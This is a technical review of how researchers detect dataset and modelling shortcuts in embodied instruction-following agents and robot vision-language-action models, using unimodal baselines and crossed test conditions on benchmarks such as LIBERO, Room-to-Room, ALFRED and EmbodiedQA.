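# Detecting dataset and modelling biases in embodied instruction-following agents through modality attribution

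## The agent, its inputs and what counts as a shortcut

An embodied instruction-following agent is a program that controls a real or simulated body to carry out tasks that a person describes in ordinary language. It receives camera images, the instruction and often some record of its own movement, and uses these to choose its next movement. Researchers usually train such agents on demonstrations and grade them by the share of tasks they complete, which shows little about how the agents used their inputs. A robot may fetch the right cup because it matched the words to the object in front of it, or because the cup stood in the same spot in every demonstration. Researchers use modality attribution to try to distinguish such cases by measuring how much each kind of input, or modality, contributes to the agent's actions.

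The trained function at the centre of the agent is its policy. Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2023), in *MAEA*, a framework for this kind of attribution, treat it as a function of three inputs:

a_t = f(V_t, L, a_(t−1))

Here V_t is the camera image at step t, L is the instruction, which is fixed for the whole run, a_(t−1) is the action the agent has just taken, and a_t is the action it takes next. *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) had used almost the same equation for navigation, with one more term for the actions currently open to the agent (it cannot go forward when it faces a wall). Policies for robot arms often take the arm's joint positions, called proprioception and written q_t, in place of the previous action. Each action changes what the camera sees next, so a run, or rollout, is a closed loop, and one early mistake can put the agent in front of images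 that no demonstration contained.

In one task from the household dataset ALFRED (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), the goal is to read a book by lamp light. The instruction tells the agent to go forward to the bed, pick up the blue book, turn right, walk to the night stand and switch on the lamp. At the first step the agent sees a bedroom and should output MoveAhead. The next few actions are also MoveAhead, and the previous action alone is a good guide to them. In front of the bed, the agent should output Pickup with a mask over the pixels of the book, so it has to match the word "book" to a region of the image. The right turn is in the text, but only the image shows when to make it. After more steps forward, the agent should output ToggleOn with a mask over the lamp, and then Stop. The inputs that matter therefore change within a single run, and an average over the fifty or so steps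 of a typical task can hide the two or three where the agent had to choose an object.

### Three test settings

In Room-to-Room the agent follows written directions through a building. Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, made the simulator from panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings, and the agent jumps between camera positions about 2.25 metres apart. It has six actions (left, right, up, down, forward and stop) and succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. Crowd workers wrote 21,567 sets of directions, averaging 29 words each. The better of the paper's agents succeeded in 38.6% of runs in buildings it had trained in and 21.8% in buildings kept out of training. Anderson and colleagues suspected that any links the agent had learned between words and images were specific to the training buildings.

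ALFRED also requires agents to handle objects. A planning program with complete knowledge of the room produced 8,055 demonstrations across 120 simulated rooms. Crowd workers watched videos of the demonstrations and wrote a one-line goal and step-by-step instructions for each. The tasks fall into seven types, such as heating something and putting it somewhere. Agents can take 13 actions, seven of which manipulate objects and require a pixel mask. Full success means that every object ends in the right place and state, but agents can also earn partial credit. For example, an agent that slices a potato and puts a slice on the counter without heating it has met two of four conditions. As in Room-to-Room, part of the test takes place in rooms absent from training. *AgentSpec* (2026) still uses the benchmark, drawing one task of each type from it.

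LIBERO simulates a robot arm at a table or kitchen counter. Liu, Zhu and colleagues designed it in *LIBERO* (2023) to study how robots learn tasks one after another, and supplied 50 human-controlled demonstrations for each of 130 tasks. Three of its suites have ten tasks each and vary one thing at a time. In the Spatial suite, the arm must put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and only location distinguishes the correct bowl. Each task in the Object suite has its own object to pick up and place. The Goal suite keeps the objects and their arrangement fixed and changes only what the arm should do with them, so a policy can do well there by learning one motion per sentence. Liu and colleagues also found that their policies did no better with encoded task descriptions than with encoded task numbers, which suggests that a sentence in LIBERO can serve as little more than a label. LIBERO has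 since become a standard test for much larger models than it was made for. *VLAFlow* (2026), for instance, still fine-tunes and evaluates on it.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Those larger models are mostly vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text, and is trained further to control a robot. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) describe the common design in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. The vision-language model, or backbone, turns images and instruction into internal representations, and either the backbone or a second network, the action expert, turns these into movements. OpenVLA, which has no action expert, divides the range of each number in a motor command into 256 bins. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains that these bins replace the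 256 least-used tokens in the model's vocabulary, so that the language model outputs movements the same way it outputs text.

Physical Intelligence's models π0 and π0.5 have an action expert, and much of the later evidence concerns them. Both are transformers, which process tokens. Each token is a vector that represents a small piece of the input or output, such as an image patch, part of a word or one action. Through attention, tokens draw information from other tokens, and a mask determines which ones each token can draw from. *π0* (2024) sorts the tokens into three blocks, in this order: images and instruction, joint state, and actions. A token can draw information from its own block and earlier ones, but not later ones. Information also flows one way in *π0.5* (2025), from the backbone to the action expert.

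The instruction can therefore reach the action in two ways, which *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the grounding pathway and the direct pathway. On the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction and action tokens then attend to the image tokens, so the words can first pick out part of the image. On the direct pathway, action tokens attend to the instruction without going through the image. Other VLAs connect their parts differently. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026), the action expert in GR00T N1.7 receives the backbone's output through separate attention layers, only some of which have access to the language. Neither GR00T N1.7 nor π0.5 has a component dedicated to matching words to objects, so any such ability comes through the backbone.

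An action expert of this type produces a chunk of actions at once, 50 of them in π0.5:

(a_t, …, a_(t+49)) = f(V_t, L, q_t)

The agent generates a chunk of actions by starting from random numbers and shifting them in small steps until they form a usable movement, a method called flow matching. The random numbers carry no information about the task, so the instruction can affect the movement only through the shifts. The robot then typically performs the first few actions of the chunk, takes new images and plans again, as *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) describes.

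### Grounding, and the rules that imitate it

Grounding means using the words of the instruction to pick out things in the current scene, and acting on those things. A network can do the first without the second, locating the named object in the image while the arm goes somewhere else, which is why Zhang and colleagues chose their title. A shortcut is an unintended rule that predicts the right action in the training data but fails once the regularities of the data no longer hold.

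Suppose a robot learns two tasks, "pick up the red mug" and "pick up the blue mug". Both mugs appear in every demonstration, with the red one always on the left and the blue one always on the right. The demonstrations for the red mug use a brown tablecloth, and those for the blue mug use a white one. At least four rules would score 100% in training. The table lists the side to which each rule sends the arm when the instruction names the red mug.

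| Rule | As in training (brown cloth, red mug left) | Mugs swapped (brown cloth, red mug right) | Cloth changed (white cloth, red mug left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the mug of the named colour | left | right | left |
| "Red" means left, "blue" means right | left | left | left |
| Brown cloth means left, white cloth means right | left | left | right |
| Brown cloth means red mug, white cloth means blue mug | left | right | right |

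The first rule is grounding. The second is an instruction shortcut, in which the agent goes to where the named object stood in training, although the object has moved. The third and fourth are scene shortcuts, in which the agent performs the task it saw in this scene during training, although the instruction is now for a different one. No single column of the table separates all four rules. If the mugs change places and the arm still goes left, it may be responding to either the word or the cloth. Zhang and colleagues ran into this ambiguity in LIBERO when they moved the requested object and saw arms return to its old position. They therefore added a second test, which keeps a familiar scene but requests a different object. The last column of the table is a test of this kind, because it pairs the white cloth from the blue task with an instruction for red.

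Gerigk and colleagues give a formal version for visual cues. Let T be the task that the language specifies, U the visual information needed to carry it out, Z a visual cue with no bearing on the task, and A the action. The image contains both U and Z. For the mugs, T is the named colour, U the positions of the mugs and Z the colour of the cloth. The condition for a shortcut is a statistical dependence in the training data,

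I_train(T; Z) > 0,

where I is mutual information: knowing the cue improves a guess at the task. The intended policy is π(A | U, T) and the shortcut policy is π(A | U, Z). Why training may fail to tell them apart follows from a substitution. If each cue occurs with only one task, then T is a function of Z in the training data, T = g(Z), and the intended policy becomes π(A | U, g(Z)). That expression depends on U and Z alone, so it is already a shortcut policy. Both give every demonstrated action the same probability, and a training loss computed from those probabilities cannot prefer either. With a looser dependence, say one red demonstration in ten on the white cloth, the shortcut makes some errors and training has something to correct.

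Gerigk and colleagues test which policy they have by swapping the pairings. In-distribution tests keep the combinations from training, (T_A, Z_A) and (T_B, Z_B), while out-of-distribution tests use (T_A, Z_B) and (T_B, Z_A). The researchers count how often the policy succeeds at the instructed task and, separately, how often it attempts the task paired with the cue in training. They need the second count because a policy can fail without taking the shortcut, for instance by reaching for the right object and dropping it.

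Their definition covers the last rule in the table exactly, since that policy still has to find a mug. The same notation can be extended to the reverse case, the instruction shortcut, in which the language is the input that carries the shortcut. Let P, a part of U, be the position of the named object. If every object has one fixed position in training, then P = h(T), and a policy can take the position from the sentence instead of looking for the object. A policy can therefore respond strongly to its instruction, and even go to a different place for each object named, without grounding any of the words.

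### Bias in the data and bias in the model

Dataset bias is a regularity in the training data that makes a shortcut available. It can result from a sensible design choice. Anderson and colleagues drew their Room-to-Room routes as shortest paths of four to six moves, and an agent that turned in a random direction and then made five forward moves reached the goal in 13.2% of test runs without using the instructions or the image. Thomason and colleagues point out that such regularities can occur in any input or combination of inputs, including the agent's own action history. Shridhar and colleagues tried to limit them in ALFRED by favouring objects and places that were still rare in the dataset when generating each new task, partly so that an agent would gain less by ignoring the language and always carrying out a common task.

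Modelling bias is a tendency of the architecture, the pretraining or the training method to favour one input, given the same data. In the mug example, four rules fit the data, and something about the model has to determine which one it learns. Gerigk and colleagues found that VLAs trained on the same demonstrations ranged from showing no shortcut behaviour to showing almost nothing else. Jain and colleagues had earlier tried to separate modelling bias from dataset bias inside the network, taking attributions before training as a sign of the architecture's bias and the change after training as the contribution of the data. The distinction holds whether or not attributions from an untrained network can be interpreted this way.

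The question is which rule a trained policy has learned, and whether measuring its use of V_t, L and a_(t−1) can reveal that rule. In the mug example, a robot that has learned "red means left" still needs the camera to close its gripper around the handle. A score for the whole run would therefore show that it uses both vision and language, as it would for a robot that looks for the red mug. The two robots differ in which input decides between left and right, and that decision may take only a few steps of the run.

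## How training data and model design produce shortcuts

A policy can learn "red means left" only if the rule holds in its demonstrations. Such rules often hold because people tend to collect robot data by repeating one task in one place.

### Regularities in the demonstrations

An agent can learn shortcuts from the order of actions alone. Thomason and colleagues tabulated how often each action follows each other action in the Room-to-Room training data, and found that a few successors are much more common than the rest. The demonstrations follow shortest paths, so they rarely contain a left turn straight after a right turn. An agent can also do fairly well by going forward an average number of times. It can use both patterns without the camera or the directions. An agent that received only its previous action and the list of available moves reached the goal in 17.1% of runs in buildings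 kept out of training, compared with 16.3% for a programmed walk in a random direction.

A scene can also give away the instruction. If a cabinet appears only in demonstrations of opening it, a policy can open cabinets without reading anything. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, analyse this case with information theory. Suppose training rewards a policy for giving the demonstrated actions a high probability. The lowest average loss it can reach is then the entropy H(a | V) from the image alone, and H(a | V, L) from the image and the instruction together. The difference is the most that the instruction can contribute, and it has an upper limit:

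H(a | V) − H(a | V, L) = I(L; a | V) ≤ H(L | V)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. In LIBERO's Goal suite, where ten tasks share one arrangement of objects, this is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, at the first step. It shrinks once the arm is visibly moving toward a target such as the stove. If a scene occurs with only one task, the uncertainty is zero from the start and the instruction cannot lower the loss. When Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with the instructions hidden, it succeeded in 99.6% of runs in the Object suite but 9.8% in the Goal suite, about what it would get by always doing the same task.

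Lian and colleagues conclude that a model cannot learn to depend on the instruction from such data. The inequality supports only the weaker claim that the loss favours neither a policy that reads the instruction nor one that ignores it, so a model that learned to read instructions in pretraining could keep doing so. In two large collections of real robot demonstrations, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, the instructions also seem to have carried information that the images lacked. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, although Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable.

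When objects always stand in the same place, a policy can act without looking for them. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe a VLA that put alphabet soup in a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot put the soup on the floor. In a test from *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a set of altered LIBERO tasks, alphabet soup replaced the salad dressing named in the instruction, and the arm grasped the soup. As with the swapped mugs, this could be a scene shortcut or an instruction shortcut.

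LIBERO's Object suite allows both shortcuts because each task has its own layout and a usual place for its object. When Zhang and colleagues requested a different object in a familiar scene, SmolVLA, TurboVLA and OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements) went to where the object from the scene's original task had been. π0, its variant π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had been in training.

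Camera positions and backgrounds can become tied to tasks because of when and where people record. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found examples in Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of over a million robot episodes from many datasets. In one dataset, from Berkeley, people moving about changed the background, and these changes coincided with changes of task. In another, from Carnegie Mellon, different tasks have different scenes. The lighting in a third, Language Table, also changes occasionally, but independently of the task, so it offers no shortcut. Xing and colleagues also used a simulator to test three policies trained on OXE, giving them the instruction "put the spoon on the towel". All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

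### When more data helps

To measure such problems across a whole collection, Xing and colleagues took the first image of each episode in 27 parts of OXE and used pretrained vision networks to turn it into a vector of length one. They define the diversity of a part D_i as

S_diversity(D_i) = 1 / E[exp(−t‖x − y‖²)]

where x and y are the vectors of two random images from D_i. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and rises as they spread out. The constant t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. Disparity applies the same idea to images from different parts, where m is the number of parts:

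S_disparity = m(m − 1) / Σ_(i≠j) E[exp(−t‖x − y‖²)], with x from D_i and y from D_j

A collection is fragmented if its parts have low diversity and high disparity, so that they form tight clusters with empty space between them.

The parts of OXE scored far lower on diversity than common image datasets. Even DROID, a robot dataset intended to be varied, scored several orders of magnitude lower. But the exponential in the score exaggerates such gaps. At t = 20, the value Xing and colleagues used, the score rises tenfold when the squared distance between images, which ranges from 0 to 4, increases by only about 0.12. Their count of tasks is easier to interpret. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks in the collection occur in more than one part.

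The link between fragmentation and shortcuts can be calculated for two sub-datasets of equal weight. Let T again be the task and Z the irrelevant cue, here the viewpoint, and suppose that the two are independent within each sub-dataset. If the sub-datasets have no tasks and no viewpoints in common, the viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset an episode comes from, and this is worth exactly one bit of information about the task. Xing and colleagues divide that bit by the average entropy of T and Z:

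Ī(T, Z) = 2 I(T; Z) / (H(T) + H(Z)) = 4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the sum of the entropies of T and Z within each sub-dataset, added across both sub-datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and Ī falls to 1/3. The viewpoint still provides one bit of information about the task, so the extra variety has not removed the link. But the viewpoint now leaves four possible tasks instead of one, and the policy needs other information to identify the right one.

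Overlap between the sub-datasets can remove the link between viewpoint and task. Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound on Ī that falls to zero when the sub-datasets share all their tasks and viewpoints. Their proof holds only if the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets, a condition they do not state. Suppose one sub-dataset has task A in 99% of its episodes and task B in the rest, with viewpoints A and B in the same proportions, and the other sub-dataset has the reverse. The bound is then zero, yet the viewpoint still predicts the task 98% of the time. Adding a few shared demonstrations may therefore weaken the link much less than the bound suggests.

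Xing and colleagues tested the idea in LIBERO's Spatial suite, with one of the two bowls removed. They built two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own set of bowl positions. They trained policies on both, then tested them on bowl positions from one sub-dataset with camera angles from the other. Across training runs, they varied the width of each range of angles (diversity), the distance between the two ranges (disparity), and the number and layout of bowl positions. The policies were π0, a smaller VLA called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which has no language input.

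When the ranges of camera angles were narrow and far apart, the policies failed every crossed test, even though there was only one bowl to pick up. As the ranges became wider or closer, the policies first stopped taking the shortcut and only later began to succeed. More bowl positions helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it had no instruction indicating what mattered. The results show that the arrangement of the data can determine whether a policy learns a shortcut. They don't show how often ordinary datasets produce one, because Xing and colleagues chose the camera angles to capture the transition.

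More variety can also make shortcuts worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but used different viewpoints for each task, MiniVLA's success in the crossed tests dropped to zero. On a real arm, they fine-tuned π0 on two tasks with different objects, each recorded from a different camera. The policy succeeded in only 20% of trials with the cameras exchanged. Human raters scored videos of the trials 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous case and 0 for none, and the average was 0.6. After Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third object from both cameras, success rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to 0. More data of the original kind would have left the camera angle just as predictive of the task. The new demonstrations did not include the two missing combinations of task and camera, but they gave the two sub-datasets a shared task,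 which was enough for the policy to stop using the angle to identify the task.

### The same demonstrations, different models

Xing and colleagues cite π0.5 as support for their view because its developers largely avoided OXE and collected data under more controlled conditions. But π0.5 still learned a shortcut when Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned it on two LIBERO Spatial tasks, each recorded from a different viewpoint. They also trained several other VLAs on the same demonstrations to test how much the model itself matters.

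Gerigk and colleagues then tested each policy on all four combinations of task and viewpoint, with 40 runs per combination and three training runs from different random seeds. In the two crossed combinations, they recorded a shortcut if the gripper was nearer to the wrong task's bowl location when it first closed. The shortcut rate is the percentage of all crossed runs in which this happened. The table gives the results for unmodified models at the largest difference in viewpoint. SmolVLA-V1 is SmolVLA with an older backbone, and SmolVLA-VLM is SmolVLA with an action expert that starts from random weights instead of pretrained ones. The last column is the percentage of crossed runs left after subtracting the average success and shortcut rates.

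| Model | Success, training combinations (%) | Success, crossed combinations (%) | Shortcut rate (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70 ± 9 | 0 ± 0 | 99 ± 1 | 1 |
| π0.5 | 66 ± 4 | 0 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 0 |
| MiniVLA | 50 ± 5 | 0 ± 1 | 100 ± 1 | 0 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37 ± 4 | 4 ± 6 | 45 ± 26 | 51 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34 ± 8 | 4 ± 5 | 17 ± 28 | 79 |
| SmolVLA | 62 ± 3 | 10 ± 1 | 0 ± 0 | 90 |

π0 and SmolVLA do about equally well on the training combinations, and nothing in those scores hints at the difference in the crossed tests. π0 nearly always went for the bowl location that matched the viewpoint. SmolVLA never did, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of crossed runs. A low shortcut rate is therefore not a sign of grounding: a policy whose gripper never closed would also score zero.

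Gerigk and colleagues write that neither SmolVLA nor SmolVLA-VLM shows any shortcut behaviour, but their own table lists a shortcut rate of 17 ± 28% for SmolVLA-VLM. Three rates can have that average and spread only if two are close to zero and one is around 50%, so one of the three training runs apparently produced a policy that took the shortcut about half the time. Results from a second simulator also weaken the claim. In that test, the robot had to place a cube on a mat to the left or right, and the training data paired a brown background with left and a white one with right. SmolVLA-VLM took the shortcut in 100% of crossed runs, while SmolVLA again took it in none.

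Since these two models differ only in the starting weights of the action expert, this is good evidence that pretraining on robot actions can protect against a shortcut. However, it did not protect π0 and π0.5, which also had such pretraining. On a real robot, SmolVLA ignored a misleading cup colour, but its shortcut rate rose to 27.5% when a towel in the background gave the same misleading cue as the cup, though this figure comes from a single training run.

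The evidence on backbones is more mixed. Gerigk and colleagues put several vision-language models into SmolVLA's architecture and found the highest shortcut rates with PaliGemma, the backbone of π0. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score on general vision-language benchmarks, but the policy built on it often took the shortcut and rarely succeeded, so benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a policy will behave. The evidence against the older SmolVLM backbone is weaker, because SmolVLA-V1's shortcut rate of 45 ± 26% overlaps with SmolVLA-VLM's 17 ± 28%, and both reached 100% in the cube task. SmolVLA and π0 also differ in more than their backbones, since SmolVLA normally keeps its backbone and visual encoder fixed during training.

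### Why one cue wins over another

The information argument suggests that models should differ in how much they rely on the instruction when the scene settles the task, because the data then permit any degree of reliance. When the scene leaves the task open, every successful policy has to use the instruction. Grant and colleagues' results fit this prediction. When they gave three VLAs an empty instruction, success in the Object suite was 22% for π0.5, 60% for X-VLA and 96% for OpenVLA-OFT. In the Goal suite, it fell to between 6% and 12% for all three.

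*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) found the same pattern when the instruction was for a different task in the same scene. OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 97% of runs in the Goal suite and in at most 1% in the Object suite. A single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all the suites scored 98% and 0%, so the same weights can follow or ignore an instruction depending on the scene. π0.5 scored 97% and 28%. In the Object suite, it did the scene's usual task in 30% of runs and neither task in 42%. The structure of the data thus has a large effect on whether a given model follows instructions, and the choice of model has a smaller but clear effect within the same suite.

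Predictability alone does not decide what a policy learns. To test whether a perfectly predictive cue would make a policy neglect its instructions, Xie and Alanwar painted a small square in the corner of every training image in the Goal suite, using one of ten colours to identify the task. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on these images and, as a control, on the originals. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of runs, against 93% for the control. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task that matched the square in 7% to 8% of runs, against 3% to 6% for the control. The policy had learned almost nothing about the cue in 15,005 training steps.

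Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the pretrained model already being able to tell the tasks apart using language, which left little error for the square to reduce. Xing and colleagues' analysis suggests another explanation. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, the first training update to each input's weight is proportional to the covariance of that input with the correct action. If two inputs are equally predictive, the one whose values lie further apart gets the larger update. A change of camera angle alters almost the whole image, whereas a small square alters only one corner, so the model may have relied less on the square because it changed the image so little. Testing a larger square, or a model with no language pretraining, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

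Pretraining also seems to explain some of the differences within the π family. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all build on PaliGemma, and Zhang and colleagues compared versions fine-tuned on the same LIBERO demonstrations. In PaliGemma, the tokens for an object's name attend strongly to the object even after it has moved. π0 and π0-FAST had lost this pattern before the LIBERO fine-tuning, but π0.5 had kept it. The difference must therefore have arisen during pretraining on robot data, so a tendency that looks like modelling bias in a fine-tuning experiment may be a dataset bias from an earlier stage. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would also have to keep the pretraining data the same, but the backbones that Gerigk and colleagues exchanged had different pretraining.

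## Training an agent without one of its inputs

Researchers look for shortcuts in a dataset by training a unimodal baseline, a policy with all but one main modality removed, and measuring how well it performs. For example, a policy trained without instructions cannot have learned to follow them, so if it still completes most of the tasks in a benchmark, the scenes must reveal what to do.

Thomason and colleagues set out the usual procedure. They took the published code for an agent, put zeros in place of some of its inputs, trained it from the start, and kept the zeros during testing. With W for the list of moves open to the agent, the full model and its three reduced versions are:

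- all inputs: f(V_t, L, a_(t−1); W)
- previous action only: f(0, 0, a_(t−1); W)
- previous action and vision: f(V_t, 0, a_(t−1); W)
- previous action and language: f(0, L, a_(t−1); W)

Each reduced version keeps the full model's architecture, parameter count and training method, so a lower score cannot come from a smaller network. Researchers compare each reduced version with the full model and with a simple baseline, such as moving at random or always giving the most common answer. A reduced version that beats the baseline has learned some regularity in its remaining inputs.

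An agent retrained without one of its inputs can learn the best rule that the remaining inputs allow. An agent that loses an input only after training cannot adapt, and may fail just because it was never trained with that input blank. But retraining also produces a different policy, with different weights. Its score therefore indicates how well an agent can perform on the dataset with the remaining inputs, not which inputs a full model uses. The score is only a lower limit on that performance, because training may not find the best rule.

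### Navigation with one input

Thomason and colleagues tested Room-to-Room and their own task, THOR-Nav, in which the agent must approach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave in a simulated kitchen. They trained the Room-to-Room agents in two ways. Under teacher forcing, the agent takes the demonstrator's action at every training step, whatever it predicted, so it sees only correct routes. Under student forcing, it takes an action sampled from its own predictions, and the loss compares its prediction with the action that follows the shortest path to the goal.

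The table gives success rates in percent, first in buildings or kitchens seen in training, then in new ones. The simple baseline is a walk in a random direction for Room-to-Room and 100 random moves for THOR-Nav.

| Inputs | Room-to-Room, teacher forcing | Room-to-Room, student forcing | THOR-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.1 / 19.6 | 38.6 / 21.8 | 77.7 / 18.1 |
| Previous action only | 18.5 / 17.1 | 4.1 / 3.2 | 4.5 / 2.9 |
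| Previous action and vision | 21.2 / 16.6 | 30.6 / 13.3 | 35.6 / 7.5 |
| Previous action and language | 23.0 / 22.1 | 15.4 / 13.9 | 4.0 / 3.5 |
| Simple baseline | 15.9 / 16.3 | 15.9 / 16.3 | 2.2 / 1.5 |

With teacher forcing, the agent that had directions but no camera did better in new buildings than the full model. Thomason and colleagues suggest that images of an unfamiliar building may add more noise than useful information. With student forcing, the full model led by about 8 points in new buildings, and none of the reduced versions matched the simple baseline there. The agent with only its previous action scored 17.1% with teacher forcing but 3.2% with student forcing, probably because the previous action helps predict the next one only along demonstrated routes. The dataset was the same throughout, so a unimodal score depends on the training method as well as the data.

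A score can also look suspiciously high because the baseline is too low. In familiar kitchens, the agent with vision but no instruction reached the right object in 35.6% of runs, which Thomason and colleagues attribute to biases in the structure of the scenes. But THOR-Nav has only three kinds of target, and if they are equally common, an agent that knows the kitchens and always goes to the fridge will be right a third of the time. In that case, 33% is a fairer baseline than the 2.2% for random moves.

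In *Are You Looking?*, Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019) repeated the Room-to-Room test with two stronger agents, Speaker-Follower and Self-Monitoring. They set the visual features to zero in training and testing, so the agents had only the directions and the geometry of the possible routes. Success rates are again in percent.

| Agent and training | Familiar buildings, with vision | Familiar buildings, without vision | New buildings, with vision | New buildings, without vision |
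|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower, student forcing | 53.3 | 29.7 | 29.0 | 31.7 |
| Speaker-Follower, teacher forcing | 40.4 | 34.1 | 29.0 | 35.2 |
| Self-Monitoring, student forcing | 62.8 | 36.1 | 40.5 | 39.7 |
| Self-Monitoring, teacher forcing | 44.0 | 34.3 | 32.8 | 32.2 |

In new buildings, Speaker-Follower did better without vision, and Self-Monitoring did about equally well with or without it. Hu and colleagues offer two explanations. The training data contain only 61 buildings, so an agent can learn to connect "staircase" with the look of one particular staircase. The agent can also move only between fixed camera positions, so the geometry often determines what the words mean. If the instruction is to turn left at the couch and there is only one place to turn left, the agent does not need to see the couch.

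To test the first part, Hu and colleagues gave the agents the names and positions of objects found by a pretrained detector. For Speaker-Follower, adding these to the image features raised success in new buildings from 29.0% to 39.8%, above the 35.2% the agent reached without vision. For Self-Monitoring, the best result with object information was 41.6%, hardly better than the 40.5% with image features alone. These results support the explanation well for Speaker-Follower but give it little support for Self-Monitoring.

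The agents with cameras seem to have relied on images a good deal, but in ways that often did not carry over to new buildings. In familiar buildings, Self-Monitoring trained with student forcing scored 27 points higher with vision than without it. Hu and colleagues also averaged the predictions of pairs of Self-Monitoring agents. In new buildings, a pair made up of one agent with vision and one without succeeded in 46.9% of runs, compared with 43.5% for two agents with vision and 41.0% for two without. The gain suggests that the two kinds of agent tended to fail on different instructions, although their individual scores were almost equal.

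### Answering questions without looking

A language prior is a regularity that lets an agent predict the right output from the words alone. The clearest case comes from embodied question answering (EQA), where the agent starts somewhere in a simulated house, receives a question such as "What color is the car?", and is supposed to go and look before it answers.

Thomason and colleagues tested question answering separately, giving the full model the last five images from a perfect route. It answered 64.0% of questions correctly, compared with 44.2% for a version with only the images, 48.8% for a version with only the question, and 19.8% for always giving the most common answer. The paper's abstract reports the 29-point difference between the last two as a gain "over published baselines", but the dataset's creators had published no baseline for this part, and Thomason and colleagues supplied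 one themselves.

The same test on a different dataset, IQUAD, found almost no prior. IQUAD uses randomly generated scenes so that the same question, such as whether the room contains a certain object, has different answers in different scenes. The question-only version scored 41.7%, the same as the simple baseline, the vision-only version scored 43.5%, and the full model scored 88.3%.

Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) showed in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* that very simple models can learn the prior in EQA. One model finds the test question in the training data, or the most similar question if there is no exact match, and gives its most common answer. It was right 48.45% of the time. Another averages the vectors for the words in the question and feeds the result to a linear classifier. It scored 50.34%, as reported in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (Wu, Jiang and Yang, 2019). These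 methods work because only 6 of the 933 test questions are missing from the training data and because the answers are unevenly distributed. The dataset's creators had removed questions with very predictable answers, but Thomason and colleagues point out that grey is still the right answer for half of the bathtubs.

Agents that moved around the house and looked usually did worse than the word-averaging model. PACMAN, the agent published with the dataset, scored 50.2% when it started 10 steps from the object, 42.3% from 30 steps and 40.8% from 50 steps. A later agent, NMC, scored 53.6%, 46.2% and 44.3% from the same distances, and beat that model only from the shortest. Anand and colleagues conclude that such agents do not use what they see effectively, and that it even hampers them.

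The second half of that conclusion fits the numbers better than the idea that the agents ignored their cameras. The dataset contains a strong language prior, but an agent that answered from the question alone would do equally well from any distance. PACMAN's score fell by almost 10 points as the distance grew, so its images must have affected its answers, often for the worse because it had failed to reach the object. When Anand and colleagues gave PACMAN's answering module images from the correct route, it scored 55.9%.

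Wu and colleagues responded that researchers should score navigation as well as answers, by measuring how much closer to the object the agent gets. From 50 steps away, their agent got 2.36 metres closer, while they list the word-averaging model at −0.44 metres, about what random movement would achieve. They argue that good navigation makes an agent's answers more credible, but it does so only weakly, since an agent can walk up to a bathtub and still answer "grey" because most bathtubs in training were grey. Measuring its accuracy on bathtubs of other colours would be a closer test. From 50 steps, their agent's answers were still less accurate than the word-averaging model's, at 47.3%.

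### When a low score means little

Shridhar and colleagues trained one version of their ALFRED agent without language and another without vision. Neither completed any validation tasks, so the researchers conclude that the tasks require both inputs. However, the full model completed only 2.4% of tasks in familiar rooms and 0.1% in new ones, so removing an input could barely lower the completion rate. Partial credit in new rooms also barely changed. The full model met 6.8% of the conditions for success, compared with 6.5% without language and 6.8% without vision. Some of this credit came from habits, such as using a memorised mask for a microwave in the middle of the image.

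The tests of single steps are more useful. Shridhar and colleagues moved the agent along the demonstration to the start of a step, then let it continue alone. In familiar rooms, the agent without language averaged 59% success on these steps and the full model 67%, after an adjustment for path length. The agent without language did much worse at going to the next place (28% against 49%) but about as well at heating something (87% against 85%). Once the demonstration has brought the agent to a microwave with a potato in its hand, the agent needs little from the instruction to choose its next action. The 59% average therefore combines steps in which the agent can infer the action from the scene with steps in which it cannot. Without vision, the agent scored under 2% on every kind of step.

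That last figure does not rule out a language prior, because an agent without a camera can fail for much simpler reasons. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) provides an example. It converts Room-to-Room routes to continuous 3D buildings, where the agent moves 25 centimetres or turns 15 degrees at a time and can get stuck on furniture. A route takes about 56 actions instead of four to six moves. The agent has a colour camera and a depth sensor. The table lists its success rates in new buildings.

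| Agent | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| All inputs | 20 |
| No colour images | 17 |
| No instruction | 17 |
| No depth | 4 |
| Neither colour nor depth | 0 |
| Random actions | 3 |
| Random direction, then straight ahead | 3 |

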